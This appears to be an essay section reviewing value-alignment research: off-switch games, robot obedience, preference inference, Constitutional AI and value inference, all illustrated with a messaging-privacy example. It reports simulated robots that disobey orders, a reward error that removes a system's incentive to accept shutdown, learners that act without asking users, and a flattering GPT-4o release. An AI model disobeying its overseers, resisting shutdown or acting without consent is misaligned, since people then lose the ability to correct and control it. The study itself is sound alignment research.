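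Researchers have proposed that the system stay unsure about people's values and ask about them. They have also proposed no longer treating preferences as the target, writing values down, and inferring unknown values from known ones.

### Staying unsure and asking people

Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley still infer preferences, but they want AI systems to treat their estimates as provisional. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

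E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the values of U that the robot considers possible. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out to be either good or bad.

The learner that still treats every value of privacy from 0 to 4 as equally likely would reject the summaries if it couldn't ask users. There is a 25% chance that privacy is worth less than 1, in which case the summaries would bring an average gain of 0.5. Asking is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The system gives up privacy only if users agree, even though the data contain no information about the value of privacy.

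Asking doesn't help in the same way when the learner has the wrong model of choice. The learner that ignored the cost of moving between apps estimates with near certainty that the summaries would be an improvement of about 0.5. If users answer as randomly as the Boltzmann choice model implies, only 62% will accept an improvement of that size. The learner therefore calculates that asking is worth 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.31, while acting at once is worth 0.5, so it adds the summaries without asking.

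Even a system that is appropriately uncertain about what people value has less reason to ask them if their answers are unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a system uncertain about everything, because it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose.

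The most important requirement is that the model include the value at all. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and disobeys when it calculates that an order is a mistake. When its model lacked some of the features she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did little harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the programmed reward function can also remove a system's reason to obey a shutdown command.

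Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot follows every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have obeyed a person's first order if it had relied on its own inference. With the right features and a suitable method of inference, it should nearly always have obeyed, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing. In the simulations, a robot that became obedient after failing this check did better than one that kept relying on its faulty model. But the check works only if the missing feature has influenced some of the orders. For example, a model that leaves out privacy will pass if nobody has yet given an order about privacy.

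Engineers have also struggled to build such systems at scale, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that this is feasible even in complex settings and stresses that the system still needs an accurate model of how people respond to it.

### Giving up preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target, however well a system infers them. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. Suppose a journalist uses a private messaging app to protect her sources, and her neighbour uses it because he dislikes adverts based on his messages. A company then offers an app that reads messages but shows no adverts. He accepts and she refuses, which an observer who knew only their earlier choices could not have predicted.

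To capture such reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option by several standards, such as privacy and convenience, weighs the evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts on the result.

Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. The options aren't equally good to her either, because if they were, an extra $100 on one side would settle the choice. A utility function can't represent this, since it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal. An observer will still see her pick a country and record a preference that she doesn't have.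 Such cases may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of preference.

People's preferences also change as they use a system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the goal is only to satisfy preferences, a system that respects its users looks the same as one that has changed what they want.

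Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would put a user's considered values ahead of a passing request, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Some of these norms could work as vetoes, much as defenders of rights think rights do. If most people say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, adding up preferences would favour allowing it, but a fair agreement might let the copyright holders refuse.

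Preferences would still be useful as data. Raters in RLHF often judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless rather than whether they would want it themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, as labs use it, already aligns models with norms of this kind, although researchers describe it as learning preferences.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how 94 much-cited papers on value alignment treat values. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values AI should follow. Some of these judgements were difficult. On average, pairs of readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values.

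The sample also favours work based on preferences. Smart and colleagues chose from papers that cited at least one of four influential papers, three of which mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles. They included nothing published after 2024. The review is good evidence that influential researchers rarely asked what values are, but it doesn't show how often preferences give the wrong answer.

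Learning more about people's values would require data on more than their choices. In an undated draft, Edelman and Zhi Xuan argue that social scientists relied on votes, purchases and clicks partly because these were much easier to collect than people's accounts of what they care about. Researchers can now use language models to interview large numbers of people. Li describes a proposal by Joe Edelman and colleagues to store a justification with each value, which would help designers notice values that came from addiction or manipulation. To represent values mathematically, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each value a separate score and using forms of logic that can express commitments over time, such as keeping a promise.

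The strongest objection is that somebody still has to measure these values and trade them off, because the app either gets the summaries or doesn't. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that separate scores only postpone the weighing. When the system acts, it must use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Role norms don't avoid this problem, since *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that they can also conflict without a common measure. A travel assistant can leave a hard choice to the traveller, but no single user can decide for everyone whether a company reads their messages.

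Training also produces trade-offs that nobody chose. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes a measure of how far training a model towards one value shifts its other values. If engineers trained an assistant to be more helpful and didn't check its respect for privacy, they might not notice that the training had weakened it.

This objection shows that designers can't avoid weighing values, but the weights could come from a public vote or a court rather than from choices. *Position* (2026) raises a separate problem with negotiation. If the negotiators hold harmful values, they may endorse those values in their agreement. The paper proposes a minimum standard that no agreement can override, but someone would have to decide what goes into it.

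### Writing the principles down

The best argument for training on written principles is that anyone can write "do not read private messages" without having seen any choices about privacy. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a list of principles, and revises it. Engineers then train the model on the revised answers. Because language models learn from text how people use words like "honest" and "private", the list doesn't have to define every term.

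Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Developers also train models on other signals, and OpenAI's rules were only one of its reward signals when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Customers may still trust the method a great deal. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because the company said that Constitutional AI aligned them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated this claim.

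Principles also have to be weighed against each other. As Spizzirri points out, "be helpful and harmless" doesn't settle what to do when the two values conflict. The model has to decide case by case, so its training determines how much each value actually counts. He also argues that fixed wording goes out of date. For example, an assistant might be required to get a user's consent before doing anything important. After months of friendly conversation, users may approve things they would once have refused, and the assistant would still be following the rule as written.

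Spizzirri objects to rules that stay fixed, though he accepts them for limited tools that people supervise from outside. Companies can revise their principles, as legislatures revise laws. But a company must first notice that a rule has stopped working, and the users who consented may not complain.

A company's own staff usually decide what the principles say. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues (2024) in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'. Consulting such groups could add values that the developers overlooked. Consultation also takes time and organization, so Li warns that communities with less of either may have less influence.

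Even a wide consultation can miss what everyone takes for granted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. A broad principle such as "avoid harm" would cover breaking the vase, and also reading private messages, but the system would have to infer that these are harms.

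### Working out unknown values from known ones

People make this kind of inference about strangers all the time. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having seen the cousin encounter one. Almost everyone values their health, and scorpions threaten it. An AI system could use the same reasoning to predict how people would feel about a new technology or a catastrophe that has never happened.

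His formula, slightly rearranged, gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x (V(x) − V(not x)) · (P(x | o) − P(x | not o))

Here r(o) is what outcome o is worth for its own sake. The sum adds up o's effects on other outcomes x. Each effect is the difference x makes to the person, multiplied by how much more likely she thinks x would be if o happened.

Suppose Miriam rates catching flu as 50 points worse than staying well, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk this winter from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 50 × 0.06, or 3 points, to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. De Font-Reaulx notes that an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program might infer from her injection that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would be mistaking a means for an end, like the learner that had a student revise forever. It also couldn't infer that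 she would want to avoid a colleague who has flu.

The method requires information about what people believe as well as what they value. If a man smokes because he wrongly thinks it is harmless, the formula can predict that he values smoking, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. He supports the proposal with research on how people make decisions and worked examples, but doesn't test it on real data.

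A more basic difficulty is that the sum includes only effects on other outcomes. Someone may want her messages to stay private even if a stranger's reading them would never affect her in any other way. That part of privacy's value belongs in r(o), and the system has to learn it from something other than those effects.

### Which proposals would notice the right?

A system that asks when it is unsure might notice that privacy matters even if nobody put privacy into its model. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot whose designer had tested its reward function only on grass and dirt. When the robot came across lava, it treated the value of lava as unknown, because a reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests as the designer's. It planned cautiously, so it went round the lava. In some versions the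 designer gave the robot no way to label lava, but the robot still avoided it because the raw sensor readings were unlike any in the tests.

A company reading people's messages would be just as unfamiliar to a system whose data included only private apps. A cautious system would leave the messages alone or ask first, although it would have no estimate of how much people value privacy. But it might be just as cautious about a new typeface, which is also missing from its data. If it raised too many false alarms, its engineers would have a reason to make it less cautious.

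The fact that the right still exists could also be evidence. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a robot sees only the state of a room Alice has been living in, and infers which preferences would have left it that way. Suppose half of Alice's convenient routes through the room would have broken a vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it had a 50% chance of surviving, and if she did, it was almost certain to survive. Finding it intact therefore roughly doubles the odds that she cares.

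When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it on the way to its own goal. Similarly, the survival of a law protecting the privacy of messages would be good evidence that people value that privacy if politicians had repeatedly tried and failed to end it, but not if nobody had ever tried.

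Asking users directly also has a limit, because people who have always had private messages may not realize what it would be like to lose them. Like tenants who couldn't see the smog, they might accept a bad deal because they underestimate the harm.

Interviews about what people value could also miss the right to privacy, since someone describing a good messaging app may talk only about speed and group chats. The norms people attach to roles are more promising. People expect postal workers not to open letters, and a system that carries messages could adopt that rule even if none of its users had ever chosen between private and public mail. The rule would then limit what the system may do, so the system wouldn't weigh privacy against the convenience of message summaries.

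Written principles would be the most reliable way to detect this right, because legislators have already written it down and a company only has to copy it. They would be less reliable for a freedom that never needed a law. Before face recognition existed, for example, nobody needed a law to walk through a crowd of strangers without being identified.

Reasoning from known values would detect either kind of right through its consequences, but might underestimate its value. Suppose users consider being blackmailed as bad as losing 20, and believe that letting the company read their messages would raise the chance of it from 1% to 4%. The formula then gives privacy a value of 20 × 0.03, or 0.6. The true value is 2, because users also value privacy for its own sake, at 1.4. The recovered share is therefore 0.3, and a system that used this estimate would still add summaries worth 1.

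This estimate would work better combined with uncertainty about how much privacy is worth for its own sake. If the system allowed for any value from 0 to 3, privacy's total value would lie between 0.6 and 3.6, with an average of 2.1, and the system would keep messages private unless users agreed to the summaries. But somebody has to choose that range. If an engineer thought that privacy could be worth at most 0.3 for its own sake, the total could be no more than 0.9, and the system would add the summaries without asking anyone.
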